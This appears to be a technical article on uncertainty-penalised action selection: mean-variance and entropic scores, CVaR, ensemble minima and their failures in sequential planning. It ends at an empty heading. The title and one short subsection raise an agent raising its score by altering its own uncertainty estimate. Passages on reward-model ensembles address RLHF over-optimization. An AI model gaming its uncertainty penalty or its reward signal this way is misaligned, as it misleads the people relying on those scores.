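# Uncertainty-aware action selection: discounting actions for uncertain outcomes, and how an agent can exploit the discount

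## Expected value, spread and the penalised score

Uncertainty-aware action selection means choosing between actions by how uncertain their outcomes are as well as how good they are on average. In its simplest form, an agent estimates each action's average payoff, subtracts a penalty that grows with the spread of possible payoffs, and takes the action with the highest score. The idea comes from portfolio theory, in which an investor accepts a lower average return in exchange for a steadier one. Machine-learning researchers have since built it into programs that plan spacecraft inspections and control simulated wind turbines.

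An agent here is any person or program that chooses between actions. For each action it predicts a distribution, which is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Each outcome has a number for how good it is, which economists call utility. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, this number is the reward, and the total over a whole task is the return. Some authors instead measure how bad an outcome is and call the number a cost or loss, which only flips the sign. The expected value, or mean, is the average of these numbers weighted by their probabilities, so an action that gives 8 or 16 on the toss of a fair coin has a mean of 12.

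The usual rule is to take the action with the highest expected value. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, describe an agent that applies this rule by forming beliefs about whatever it does not know, averaging each action's loss over those beliefs, and picking the action with the smallest average. They stress that this choice is optimal only given the agent's beliefs. If those beliefs are wrong, the action can be a poor one.

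An agent that acts repeatedly follows a policy, a rule that maps the current situation to an action or to a probability for each action. Like a single action, a policy has a mean return and a spread of returns, so what follows applies to both.

### The score and the running example

The two common measures of spread are the variance and the standard deviation. The variance is the average squared distance of the outcomes from their mean. For the action that yields 8 or 16, both outcomes lie 4 away from the mean, so the variance is 16. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, here 4, and it has the same units as the payoff. The variance is also the smallest expected squared error an agent can achieve when it has to guess the outcome in advance, which it does by guessing the mean.

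The basic penalised score is

score = mean − λ × standard deviation

where λ, the penalty weight, is the number of units of expected value the agent gives up to be rid of one unit of spread. At λ = 0 the agent is risk-neutral and the usual rule returns.

The running example has three actions, each with two equally likely rewards. Action A yields 9 or 11, B yields 8 or 16, and C yields 3 or 27.

| Action | Mean | Standard deviation | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 1 |
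|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 10 | 9.5 | 9 |
| B | 12 | 4 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| C | 15 | 12 | 15 | 9 | 3 |

A risk-neutral agent picks C. With a weight of λ = 0.5 the agent picks B, and with λ = 1 it picks A. The choice changes from C to B at λ = 0.375 and from B to A at about λ = 0.67, where the two actions' scores are equal. Between those values B has the highest score, although it has neither the highest mean nor the lowest spread.

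The score depends only on the mean and the standard deviation. An action with a 90% chance of gaining 19 and a 10% chance of losing 21 has the same mean and standard deviation as C, and so does one with a 90% chance of gaining 11 and a 10% chance of gaining 51. The agent therefore ranks the rare disaster and the rare windfall equally, whatever the penalty weight. Other penalty formulas treat them differently, and which formula is suitable depends partly on why a penalty is wanted.

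*Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clements, Van Delft and colleagues, 2019) describes a small experiment with nearly the same structure as the table. An agent crosses a grid of ten squares to reach a goal worth 10 points, losing a point at each step. The short path runs along a cliff edge, where a gust has a 5% chance of knocking the agent off on each windy square. This path has an expected return of 4.8, while the path away from the edge always returns 4. The agent learned to take the cliff path with λ = 0 and the safe path with λ = 0.5. The mean returns differ by 0.8, so with λ = 0.5 any standard deviation above 1.6 on the cliff path reverses the ranking.

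*Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Abdin, 2026) applied a penalty to a larger planning problem. A spacecraft with a limited time budget chooses which of five satellites to inspect next. Some targets are in a high-risk state, such as tumbling, and inspecting one of these either succeeds and earns a premium or fails and incurs a loss. Abdin set the premium so that the risky inspection is better on average. For each target, a neural network predicts quantiles, the values below which given fractions of the returns should fall, and the planner uses them to compute a mean and a variance. Compared with risk-neutral planners, those trained with a penalty had about half the variance in mission return, a lower mean return and a lower probability of a mission loss.

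Abdin's penalty is λ times the variance, so a weight chosen for it does not carry over to a score that uses the standard deviation. In the running example, C still scores highest, at 11.4, with a weight of 0.3 on the standard deviation. The same weight on the variance puts A first, with scores of 9.7 for A, 7.2 for B and −28.2 for C.

### Chance and ignorance

The spread in an action's possible rewards can come from two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance and remains however much the agent learns, while epistemic uncertainty comes from the agent's ignorance and shrinks as it learns. The wind on the cliff path creates aleatoric uncertainty even for an agent that knows the 5% figure. An agent that has never been there and does not know how often the wind blows also has epistemic uncertainty.

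The law of total variance separates the two. Suppose the agent has several models of the world, each of which might be the right one, and each model predicts a mean and a variance for the action. Then

total variance = average of the models' variances + variance of the models' means

The average of the models' variances is the variance due to chance, which would remain even if the agent knew which model was right, and the variance of their means is the part due to not knowing which one is.

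Suppose the agent has two models of B and thinks them equally likely. One predicts a mean of 10 and the other a mean of 14, each with a variance of 12. The overall mean is still 12. The total variance is the average of the two models' variances, which is 12, plus the variance of their means, which is 4 because each mean lies 2 away from the overall mean. The total is 16, which matches the standard deviation of 4 in the table. Three quarters of B's variance is therefore due to chance, and one quarter is due to the agent's ignorance about which model is right.

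Variances add up in this way, but standard deviations do not. B's chance part has a standard deviation of about 3.46 and its ignorance part has one of 2, but the whole has one of 4. This is why *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017), which gives each part its own penalty weight, combines the weighted parts as variances before taking the square root.

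Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the division between chance and ignorance a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either depending on what the model takes as input. For example, a gust of wind is chance to an agent without a wind gauge but partly predictable to an agent with one. Bickford Smith and colleagues go further and argue that researchers have used the two words for several distinct quantities, including the noise in the training data, the noise in the test data and the uncertainty a model would have left after unlimited data. The convention works for the penalised score as long as one states the set of models, because the two terms of the law are then well defined.

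Epistemic uncertainty does not always shrink as the agent learns. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows this with a constructed example. A hidden coin has landed heads or tails. All the training data come from one place, where the observations are random and unrelated to the coin. The agent has to predict an observation at a second place, where the observation reveals how the coin landed. Even a million more observations from the first place would not reduce the agent's uncertainty, but one from the second would remove it entirely. Some epistemic uncertainty can therefore be reduced only with a different kind of data, and an agent that gathers more of the same kind may keep learning without reducing it.

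### Estimating ignorance with an ensemble

A person can write down two models of B, but nobody can list every setting of a neural network's millions of adjustable numbers that fits the data. The common substitute is an ensemble of networks trained separately on the same task. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) describes ensemble members that share one design but differ in their random starting values and the order in which they see the data. They may therefore settle on different solutions. Their predictions should be close where the data determine the answer, and can differ elsewhere. The variance of their means is then used as the epistemic term in the law of total variance. If each member also predicts a variance, the average of those variances supplies the aleatoric term. Without that extra output, the ensemble's spread covers only epistemic uncertainty and is not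 a full error bar.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of an ensemble working as intended. The researchers trained the ensemble on records of choices between two slot-machine arms, but nobody had ever pulled the second arm. The members' estimates of the first arm's payoff were close together, while their estimates for the second arm were spread about ten times as widely.

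The estimate depends on the members disagreeing where they should. If they all converge on nearly the same solution, their spread is narrow even when that solution is wrong. Computing budgets often allow only a few members, which makes the estimated variance unstable. Because the members differ only through the randomness of training, their spread also leaves out the uncertainty from having drawn one dataset and not another. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that training randomness appears to account for most of the total, which would explain why ensembles work as well as they do.

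Young's hidden coin puzzle shows that the disagreement between networks can still badly underestimate epistemic uncertainty. In a noisy version of the puzzle, the observation at the second place matches the coin nine times in ten. Networks trained to forecast well over both settings of the coin all learn the same fifty-fifty answer. In Young's experiment, the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368 nats (a unit of information), while the estimate from the disagreement of eight networks fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end. Young also proves that the estimate can be too high. In linear models with more adjustable parameters than data points, the disagreement depends on the engineer's choice of scale for the random starting values, and it can exceed the true uncertainty by any factor.

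These are extreme cases, and Young places practical ensembles somewhere between them. The cases do not conflict with the more favourable finding about training randomness, because that finding came from comparing ensembles with networks retrained on resampled versions of the same data, and resampling cannot reveal a hidden coin either. An ensemble's spread is evidence about the kind of ignorance that the available data could have resolved.

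### Which part the penalty targets

The ranking of actions can depend on whether the penalty applies to the whole spread, to chance alone or to ignorance alone. Suppose all of A's small spread is chance and the penalty weight is 0.9. Penalising the whole spread puts A ahead of B by 9.1 to 8.4, and penalising chance alone puts A ahead by 9.1 to about 8.9. Penalising ignorance alone puts B ahead by 10.2 to 10.

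Depeweg and colleagues found that the better kind of uncertainty to penalise depended on the task. They trained policies on fixed records from two simulators, using a learned model of each system, and then measured the real cost and the model's prediction error. On a simulated industrial plant, penalising epistemic uncertainty alone gave the best trade-off between cost and error, and adding a penalty on chance made it worse. The records came from a controller that had kept the plant within a narrow range, so the main danger was a policy that looked good only because the model was wrong outside that range. On the wind turbine simulator, the best policies had a heavy penalty on chance. The researchers suggest this is because the noisy conditions there are the ones in which turbulence strongly affects the cost.

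Penalising ignorance also keeps the agent away from actions it has not tried. In the slot-machine example of Ni and colleagues, a large enough penalty weight makes the agent choose the familiar arm every time, even when the other arm is better. With no penalty, an agent trained over the range of plausible payoffs tries the unknown arm and then settles on whichever arm pays more. If the unknown arm is worse, the agent loses a little reward on the few pulls it takes to find out.

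Clements and colleagues therefore penalise aleatoric uncertainty and use epistemic uncertainty to drive exploration. Their agent subtracts λ times the aleatoric standard deviation from each action's mean, then adds random variation to the score in proportion to the action's epistemic standard deviation, so that poorly understood actions sometimes score highest. This works only if the agent can tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart. A version that treated all the spread in its predictions as aleatoric was slower to find the safe path and fell off the cliff more often while learning. Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, point out the opposite problem, that an agent exploring by an estimate that combines the two may head for places that are merely noisy, where there is little to learn.

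### Spread as something the agent can change

So far we have treated each action's spread as fixed, but the agent's own behaviour can change it, and reducing the spread raises the score. For example, B scores 10 at a weight of 0.5. Suppose the agent can first act to make B's outcome less variable, giving up one unit of expected value, so that B has a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of 1. The score rises to 10.5, so the agent ranks this option higher even though it expects less value from it.

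The agent can also choose what to learn. A free test that shows which of the two models of B is right removes the agent's ignorance and leaves a standard deviation of 3.46. B's score then becomes about 8.27 or 12.27, depending on the result, and 10.27 on average.

A change in the estimate alone can also raise the score. Suppose further training leads both models to predict a mean of 12 for B, although the agent has learned nothing new about B. The estimated standard deviation is again 3.46 and the score is again 10.27, the same gain that the test produced on average.

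## Formulas for discounting an action by its spread

Several formulas turn a distribution of rewards into one number that accounts for spread, and they can rank the same actions differently. The table applies five of them to the running example, in which a fair coin decides whether A yields 9 or 11, B yields 8 or 16, and C yields 3 or 27. It also includes the two lopsided actions with the same mean and standard deviation as C: the rare disaster (19 nine times in ten, otherwise −21) and the rare windfall (11 nine times in ten, otherwise 51).

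| Rule | Setting | A | B | C | Rare disaster | Rare windfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean minus variance | λ = 0.1 | 9.9 | 10.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | λ = 0.5 | 9.5 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Entropic score | β = 5 | 9.90 | 10.55 | 6.42 | −9.50 | 11.53 |
| Conditional value at risk | worst 10% | 9 | 8 | 3 | −21 | 11 |
| Minimum over an ensemble | two models | 10 | 10 | 11 | – | – |

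The last row has gaps because the minimum depends on what each model predicts, and the example has no models of the lopsided actions.

### Mean minus variance

Harry Markowitz proposed a trade-off between mean and variance for choosing investments in 1952. In its simplest form it is

score = mean − λ × variance

With a weight of 0.1, B's variance of 16 lowers its score by 1.6 to 10.4, just above A's score. C's score falls by 14.4. B scores highest for any weight between about 0.023 and 0.133.

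*Optimization of Risk Measures* points out one drawback, that the mean and the variance have different units. Counting the rewards in points worth a tenth as much makes every reward ten times larger. B's mean becomes 120 but its variance becomes 1,600, so at the same weight of 0.1 its score is −40. A scores 90 and moves ahead, although nothing about the actions has changed. Shrinking the weight to 0.01 restores the old ranking.

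The same formula appears in the training of language models, where a reward model (a network trained on human judgements) scores each answer. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version that uses an ensemble of reward models and scores an answer as the average of their scores minus λ times the variance. The penalty therefore depends on how much the models' scores differ, not on chance in the world.

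### Mean minus standard deviation

The basic penalised score, mean − λ × standard deviation, ranks actions the same way whatever units the reward is in. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) presents this penalty and a variance penalty as alternatives, and notes that the variance penalty is harsher on very uncertain answers.

The score is also a lower confidence bound, a level that the outcome should exceed with a known probability. Normally distributed outcomes fall more than one standard deviation below the mean about 16% of the time, and more than 1.28 standard deviations below it 10% of the time. The probabilities differ for other distributions. For example, at λ = 1 the bound for B is 8, and B yields 8 half the time.

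*Offline Contextual Bandits for Wireless Network Optimization* (2021) applies the bound to an ensemble. The researchers trained several neural networks on resampled versions of one dataset. For each action, they subtracted a multiple of the predictions' standard deviation from the average prediction, then chose the action with the highest result. They wanted to keep the search away from settings where the model might be biased.

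Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, calls such a margin appealing but objects that it doesn't adequately account for how bad the outcomes beyond it are.

### The entropic score

Unlike the variance and standard-deviation penalties, the entropic score depends on the shape of the distribution:

score = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

Here r is the reward, E is the expected value and log is the natural logarithm. β is a positive number in the same units as the reward, and a smaller β makes the agent more cautious. For B with β = 5, the two rewards give exp(−8/5) = 0.202 and exp(−16/5) = 0.041. Their average is 0.121, its logarithm is −2.109, and multiplying by −5 gives a score of 10.55. The score is below the mean reward because the low reward contributes five times as much to the average as the high one.

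The formula comes from exponential utility. Suppose an agent's satisfaction with a reward r is 1 − exp(−r/β), which rises with r but ever more slowly. The agent's certainty equivalent for a gamble is the sure reward that would give it the same expected satisfaction, and solving for that reward gives the entropic score. An agent with β = 5 is therefore indifferent between B and a sure 10.55. (The score also equals a worst case over beliefs close to the agent's own, which is one of the reasons for using it.)

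When the spread is small compared with β, the entropic score is close to mean − variance/(2β), so a β of 5 corresponds to a variance weight of 0.1. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023) derive this approximation from a series expansion in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*. The two rules nearly agree about A and B, but C scores 6.42 under the entropic rule and 0.6 under the variance penalty. The entropic score can't fall below an action's worst outcome, which is 3 for C, but the variance-penalized score can.

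The higher terms of the expansion depend on the shape of the distribution, so the rare disaster's score drops to −9.50 and the rare windfall's rises to 11.53, above B's. But the size of a large gain barely affects the score. If the windfall's 51 became a million, its score would rise by less than 0.001.

Adding 5 to every outcome raises the entropic score by exactly 5. According to *Minimizing Spectral Risk Measures Applied to Markov Decision Processes* (2020), only exponential utility and the plain mean have certainty equivalents with this property. Doubling every reward, however, doubles the score only if β also doubles. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) notes that a good β can be hard to choose in practice.

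### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk is the mean of the worst outcomes, up to a chosen share of the probability:

score = mean of the worst α of outcomes

An agent can estimate it at α = 10% by drawing a thousand outcomes from its predictions and averaging the lowest hundred. (Finance texts usually apply it to losses, with the sign reversed.) Among the coin tosses of the running example, the worst 10% of outcomes contains only the lower reward, so A scores highest, at 9. The rare windfall scores 11, and the rare disaster scores −21.

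The share α controls the size of the discount, as a penalty weight does. When α is 100%, the score is the ordinary mean. When α is two thirds, the worst outcomes of B are the half of all cases in which it yields 8 and a further sixth in which it yields 16. Their mean is 10, so B ranks above A, which scores 9.5, and C, which scores 9. *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions* (2018) gives a closed form for normal outcomes, among other cases. The worst 10% of normal outcomes average about 1.75 standard deviations below the mean, so setting α to 10% ranks such actions the same way as a standard-deviation penalty with a weight of about 1.75.

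A simpler measure, value at risk, uses only the boundary of the worst 10% of outcomes, so it does not reflect how bad the outcomes below that boundary are. Conditional value at risk does, but it leaves out everything above the boundary. With a 10% cutoff, it gives an action that yields 9 or 1,000 on a coin toss the same score as A.

### The minimum over an ensemble

An agent with several models can value each action by the lowest mean that any of them predicts:

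score = lowest of the models' predicted means

Suppose, as before, that A's spread is all due to chance and that the two models of B predict means of 10 and 14. Suppose two models of C put the chance of the high reward at one third and two thirds, which gives means of 11 and 19. The lowest mean is 10 for A, 10 for B and 11 for C. Choosing by the lowest mean guards against a wrong model but doesn't discount for chance, so the agent picks C even though, under both models, C yields only 3 at least a third of the time.

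For training with reward models, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) argues for taking the minimum score across the ensemble, because the minimum does not overestimate an answer as long as at least one member does not. The average can still overestimate it, since one member's inflated score raises the average.

The minimum does not depend on how far the other members lie above the lowest, so predictions of 10 and 14 give the same value as predictions of 10 and 100. Adding members to the ensemble lowers the minimum on average, which makes the agent more cautious. If the predictions are normally distributed, the lowest of two lies on average 0.56 standard deviations below their common mean, the lowest of five 1.16 below, and the lowest of ten 1.54 below.

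*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) shows that several of these rules are cases of the entropic score applied to an answer's uncertain reward. The score approaches the average reward as β grows and the ensemble's minimum as β shrinks towards zero. If the uncertain reward is normally distributed, the score equals the mean minus λ times the variance, with λ = 1/(2β).

### Rejecting a plainly better action

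Subtracting a multiple of the variance from an action's mean reward can make an agent choose a dominated action. One action dominates another if it yields at least as much in every case and more in some. For example, a coin toss that yields 1 or 11 dominates a sure reward of 1. The toss has a mean of 6 and a variance of 25, so with a variance weight of 0.25 it scores 6 − 6.25 = −0.25. The sure reward has no variance and scores 1, so the agent takes it.

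The failure happens because improving an outcome can increase the variance penalty by more than it increases the mean. Raising one outcome slightly raises the mean in proportion to that outcome's probability, and also raises the variance if the outcome lies above the mean. The two effects on the score cancel when the outcome lies 1/(2λ) above the mean, and raising it further lowers the score. With λ = 0.25, the limit is 2, and the 11 lies 5 above its mean. If the agent could throw reward away, it would cut the 11 to 5, since a toss for 1 or 5 has a mean of 3, a variance of 4 and a score of 2.

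This can happen even when rewards are close together. *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) repeats an example with four equally likely payoffs. With a variance weight of 1, the payoffs 1, 2, 3 and 4 score 1.25, but raising the 4 to 5 lowers the score to about 0.56.

A standard-deviation penalty fails in the same way. The coin toss for 1 or 11 loses to the sure 1 only at weights above 1, but with a rarer gain, the gamble loses at lower weights. If the 11 comes up one time in ten, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 3, so at a weight of 0.5 the gamble scores 0.5, less than the sure 1. At that weight, adding a less than 20% chance of a gain to a sure reward lowers its score, however large the gain is.

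The Norwegian insurance theorist Karl Borch argued in 1969 that the problem affects any rule that judges gambles by mean and variance alone. If an agent using such a rule is indifferent between two different pairs of values, Borch showed how to construct two gambles with exactly those values, one of which is plainly better. Johnstone and Lindley (2013), in *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility*, give a numerical example. One lottery ticket pays 25 or −5 with equal chances, and another pays 45 or −5 with equal chances. Their means are 10 and 20, and their variances are 225 and 625. At a variance weight of 0.025 both tickets score 4.375, and at any higher weight the worse ticket ranks first. Borch concluded that nobody should use mean-variance analysis in practice. Johnstone and Lindley think this goes too far, because the rule can still work well if one limits the kinds of gamble it has to rank.

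An agent that maximises the expected value of an increasing utility function never chooses a dominated action over the one that dominates it. The dominating action gives at least as much utility in every case and more in some, so its average utility is higher. The entropic score has the same property because it ranks actions by their expected exponential utility. With β = 2, which corresponds to a variance weight of 0.25, the toss for 1 or 11 scores 2.37 and the sure reward scores 1.

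Conditional value at risk never ranks a dominated action higher either, because improving some outcomes cannot lower the average of the worst ones. But it can produce a tie, as it does between the toss for 1 or 11 and the sure reward of 1, because the worst 10% of the toss's outcomes are all 1. The ensemble minimum also never ranks a dominated action higher, provided every model's estimate for the better action is at least as high as its estimate for the dominated one.

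The variance rule can also be repaired. In 2009, Maccheroni and colleagues proposed a repair that in effect cuts off high payoffs at the point where they start to lower the score, so the toss for 1 or 11 counts as a toss for 1 or 5 and scores 2. But a toss for 1 or 12 also counts as 1 or 5, so the agent is indifferent between the two tosses. Wang and colleagues remove these ties by setting a minimum credit for every improvement. If the minimum is one half, an improvement raises the score by at least half of what it adds to the mean.

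### When mean and variance are enough

The variance rule ranks actions the same way as expected utility when all outcomes are normal and the agent has exponential utility. Johnstone and Lindley show that the expected utility is then 1 − exp(−κ × mean + κ² × variance/2), where κ = 1/β. This rises exactly when the variance rule's score, mean − κ × variance/2, rises. The dominance problem also disappears. If two normal distributions have different variances, the wider one has more probability both far below and far above the mean, so neither dominates the other.

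With quadratic utility, expected utility also depends only on the mean and variance, even if payoffs are not normally distributed. If the utility of a payoff x is 2ax − x², its expected value is 2a × mean − mean² − variance. But this utility peaks at x = a, and beyond that point more money makes the agent worse off. The rule is sound only if every possible payoff, not just the mean, is at most a.

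The normal case is also fragile, because a coin toss between two normally distributed gambles is usually not normally distributed. An agent regularly creates such mixtures when its later choices depend on earlier random outcomes.

### Sequences of actions

An agent that acts repeatedly usually wants to discount the spread of its total reward. Expected values add up over steps, so an agent that maximizes only the expected total can plan backwards. It finds the best last action in each situation, uses the resulting values to choose the action before it, and repeats this back to the start. Variances don't add up this way, because the variance of a two-step total is the sum of the two variances plus twice their covariance, which measures how the two rewards move together. The best second action can therefore depend on the reward from the first.

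For example, suppose an agent with a variance weight of 0.25 can accept a sure 9 and stop, or play a two-step game. In the game, a coin toss pays 0 or 10, and the agent can then take or decline a guaranteed 10. If it always takes the guaranteed 10, its total is 10 or 20, with a mean of 15, a variance of 25 and a score of 8.75. If it takes the guaranteed 10 only when the coin pays 0, its total is always 10, so the variance is 0 and the score is 10. The agent therefore scores highest by playing the game and declining the guaranteed 10 if it wins the toss.

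Now suppose the coin pays 10. The agent no longer faces any uncertainty and has a choice between a total of 20 and a total of 10. It takes the money and abandons its plan. This behaviour scores 8.75 when judged from the start, so the agent would have done better by its own standard to accept the 9.

The game adapts an example from Mannor and Tsitsiklis's *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2011). A Markov decision process is the standard model of step-by-step choice, in which the current state and action determine the chances of each reward and next state. Mannor and Tsitsiklis add that an agent that receives unexpectedly large rewards early on may even seek out losses to keep the variance small.

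A plan is time-consistent if the rest of it is still optimal at every later point, and the plan in the game is not time-consistent. *Time-Consistency in the Mean-Variance Problem* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) compares the usual responses. The agent can commit in advance, which secures the score of 10 in the game. Or it can treat its later self as another player, foresee that it will take the money after a win, and accept the 9. In the paper's model of an investor, committing in advance gives the better result whenever there are two or more periods, and the gap widens with the number of periods.

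They also show that the conflict disappears if the agent plans for the whole distribution of possible situations instead of only the one it is in. In the game, this means the agent must still give weight to the coin result that did not happen when it makes its second decision. It chooses a single rule for both results, and the best rule is still to decline after a win.

The entropic score avoids the conflict without this device. With β = 2, always taking the 10 scores 11.37 at the start, and the agent still wants the 10 after either result. Because the exponential of a sum is a product, any reward already received adds the same amount to the score of every remaining option. An agent can therefore plan backwards with

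value of an action = −β log E[exp(−(r + V)/β)]

where r is the immediate reward and V is the value of the situation that follows. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) writes out this recursion, and *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* reports that no other risk measure satisfies one of this kind for the total reward. (The plain mean is the limiting case as β grows.)

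*Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) proves that the mean is the only score that is finite for every gamble whose moments are all finite, adds up over independent gambles, and respects stochastic dominance. The entropic score has the last two properties where it is finite, but it is minus infinity for some gambles with finite moments because their tail of losses is too heavy.

Conditional value at risk is harder to plan with. A popular method tracks the current risk level, the share α of worst outcomes that still matters, alongside the state and updates it at each step. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) prove in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that this method can miss the best policy however finely the risk levels are divided. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) gives an example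 in which agents that start with levels of 25%, 50% and 75% all reach the same state at a level of 50%, but each needs a different action there, so no policy that depends only on the state and the current level can be optimal for all three. An agent can track its accumulated reward instead, but this adds a continuous variable that makes the problem computationally demanding.

### How hard it is to find the best plan

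Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy reaches a given mean while keeping the variance of the total below a given limit. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size.

Their proof uses a simple game. With probability one half, the game ends immediately and gives no reward. Otherwise the agent goes through a list of whole numbers and chooses whether to gain or lose each one. The variance is zero only if the gains and losses cancel exactly. This is easy with 3, 5 and 8, since 3 + 5 − 8 = 0. For a long list of large numbers, deciding whether they can cancel is a famous hard problem.

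The difficulty comes from the size of the numbers. If rewards are whole numbers of moderate size, the agent can keep a running total, and the mean of the final total and the mean of its square both become linear functions of the probabilities. Mannor and Tsitsiklis use this to approximate the best trade-off to any chosen accuracy in time polynomial in the size of the rewards. Policies that depend only on the time and the current state, and not on the running total, perform worse and are harder to optimise. The problem stays NP-hard for these policies even when all the numbers are small.

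More recent algorithms use the fact that the variance of the total is the smallest possible expected squared distance between the total and a fixed number y. The agent guesses y, then maximises the expected value of total − λ × (total − y)² by planning backwards with a running total. It then sets y to the mean total under the resulting policy and repeats.

In *Global Algorithms for Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Xia and Ma (2023) use the idea to find the best policy overall by repeatedly ruling out policies that cannot be optimal. Their result concerns the long-run variance of the reward per step, not the variance of the total reward. A policy that alternates between rewards of 0 and 10 has a per-step variance of 25, although its total over any even number of steps is certain.

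*Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Xia and Yu, 2025) gives an algorithm for the total over a fixed number of steps. It is guaranteed to reach a local optimum, a policy that small changes cannot improve, but not necessarily the best policy overall. In the two-step game, it can stop at the worse of two policies. If the agent starts by always taking the 10, the guess y is 15. After a win, taking the 10 is then worth 20 − 0.25 × 25 = 13.75 and declining it is worth 3.75, so the policy does not change and the score stays at 8.75. If the agent starts with the better plan, which declines the 10 after a win, y is 10. Declining after a win is then worth 10 and taking the 10 is worth −5, so the score stays at 10. Xia and Yu give a condition under which the algorithm reaches the best policy overall. Investment over several periods meets this condition,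 but in their inventory management experiments the algorithm found only local optima.

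## Reasons for discounting uncertain actions

Different fields give different reasons for accepting a lower expected value in exchange for less spread. Economists appeal to risk aversion, because an extra dollar is usually worth less to someone who already has plenty. Control theorists want decisions that still work if the agent's probabilities are somewhat wrong. Decision analysts point out that the action with the highest estimated value is often overestimated. These arguments apply to different kinds of spread, so a reason for one discount may not support another.

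### Risk aversion

Suppose the rewards in the running example are sums of money, and that the chosen action's payoff will be all the money the agent has. An extra dollar is worth more to an agent with $3 than to an agent with $27. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility and describe it with a utility function u that rises ever more slowly. An agent that maximises expected utility averages the utilities of the possible amounts, not the amounts themselves. Its certainty equivalent, in the general form given in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026), converts that average back into money:

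certainty equivalent = u⁻¹(E[u(X)])

Here X is the uncertain amount, and u⁻¹ turns a utility back into the amount that has it.

If u is the logarithm, the certainty equivalent of a coin toss between two amounts is the square root of their product. A is then worth a sure $9.95, B $11.31 and C $9, so the agent picks B. The discount comes entirely from the curvature of u, not from a subtracted penalty, and would vanish if u were a straight line.

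The argument assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and that the outcomes are amounts of something with diminishing marginal utility. It applies to the whole spread of outcomes, whether the spread comes from chance or from the agent's ignorance. The agent may know that C's coin is fair, or it may think the chance of the high reward is equally likely to be one third or two thirds. In both cases the probability of $27 on a single toss is one half, so the certainty equivalent is still $9.

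### Small stakes

The discount depends on how large the gamble is compared with what the agent already owns. If the agent with logarithmic utility starts with $100, C is worth $14.37, B $11.93 and A just under $10, so the agent picks C. If it starts with $10,000, the discount on C is less than one cent.

The economist Matthew Rabin argues in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (2000) that diminishing marginal utility cannot explain why people are cautious about small sums. He considers a person who, at any level of wealth, would turn down a coin toss that loses $10 or gains $11. The next $11 must be worth no more to this person than the last $10, so each of the next 11 dollars is worth on average at most 10/11 as much as each of the last 10. The same reasoning applies each time the person becomes $11 richer. After 20 such steps, at $220, a dollar is worth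 at most 3/20 as much as at the start, and after 80 steps, at $880, at most 1/2,000 as much.

Because the values shrink geometrically, all possible gains together are worth at most 110 times as much as one of the person's last ten dollars. Running the steps backwards shows that losing $100 costs at least 149 times as much as one of those dollars. The person must therefore refuse a coin toss between losing $100 and gaining any amount, however large.

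The general theorem in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* holds for any increasing, concave utility function, and it doesn't require the person to refuse the small bet at every level of wealth. Suppose someone turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 whenever they have less than $350,000. According to Rabin, if they have $340,000, they must also turn down an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670.

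Many people refuse the small bets, but few would refuse the large ones. Rabin suggests that loss aversion explains this better, since people dislike a loss from their current position more than they like an equal gain. Loss aversion may describe people well, but that isn't obviously a reason to build it into an agent.

Exponential utility, which some researchers use as a training target for AI agents, has the same difficulty. Rabin cites an example in which an agent with this utility is indifferent between a sure $7 and a coin toss for $0 or $21. Its β is then about 14.5, and the sure $7 has a utility of 0.38 on a scale where no prize can exceed 1. The agent therefore prefers the $7 to any gamble with less than about a 38% chance of paying out, even if the prize is a billion dollars.

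An agent's choice can also depend on whether it scores bets separately or together. The economist Paul Samuelson wrote about a colleague who refused an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $200. Rabin notes that a hundred of these bets together have an expected gain of $5,000 and only a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing any money. A standard-deviation penalty with λ = 0.5 gives a single bet a score of 50 − 75 = −25 and the hundred bets together a score of 5,000 − 750 = 4,250. An agent that scores the bets one at a time will refuse all hundred, although it would accept them as a package. With a variance penalty, grouping doesn't change the decision, because the variances of independent bets add up.

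### Why utility needs no further penalty

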